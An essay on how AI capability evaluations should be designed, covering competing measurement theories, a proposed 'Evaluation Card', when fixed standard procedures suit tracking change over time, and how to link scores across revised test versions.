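When evaluators disagree about the concept they are measuring, there may be no error to fix. *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (Jo and Wilson, 2026) shows that the same model answers support different conclusions under different theories of capability. A plain average weights every question equally. Item response theory gives more weight to questions that separate strong models from weak ones, so two models with the same accuracy can receive different ability estimates. Another theory treats capability as a set of skills that a model either has or lacks. The evaluator must then decide whether answering a question requires all the relevant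 skills or any one of them.

Jo and Wilson don't think any of these theories is best for every purpose, so they propose an "Evaluation Card" on which evaluators state their assumptions. If a standards body required the plain average instead, reports would agree, but readers would have less reason to ask what the average means. Similarly, if everyone had to report one-try attack success rates, readers would have less reason to ask what a persistent attacker can achieve.

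Supporters of standards are right, up to a point, that comparison over time needs a fixed procedure. Claude Opus 5 lost 12 points on Artificial Analysis's index because the company changed the tests, not because the model got worse. If a procedure has the same total error in both years, the error cancels out when one year's score is subtracted from the other's, as it does when one evaluator compares two models.

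A measurement procedure can be inaccurate and still measure change, as long as its error stays constant. Keeping the tasks fixed on SWE-bench Verified was not enough to ensure this, because memorised answers may have raised the scores and some developers changed their tools and settings between releases. Evaluators can check whether a scorer's error is stable by having people label a fresh sample of outputs each year. If the gap between the scorer's results and the labels grows, the trend is no longer reliable.

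A fixed procedure is therefore the right choice for tracking change in a quantity whose definition people accept, as long as such checks show that the error is stable. The critics have the stronger case when the question is how much of a property a model has, or when people disagree about what the property is. In both cases, several procedures with published definitions are more useful than one standard, as with ARC Prize's separate scores for its two harnesses.

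ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes a second NIST draft, from August 2026, that helps organisations design their own assessments instead of relying on one-size-fits-all tests. Organisations could measure different things and still record their methods in a common format.

Standards also have to change when tests become too easy or evaluators find faults in them. Euro NCAP, which crash-tests new cars in Europe, has revised its tests many times since 1997 and marks ratings from different periods as not comparable. AI evaluators can often make old and new scores comparable by running both versions of a test on the same models. If a model scores 60 on the old version and 48 on the new one, the change in the test accounts for the 12-point drop. An evaluator can join the two series by adding a constant only if the drop is about the same for several models.
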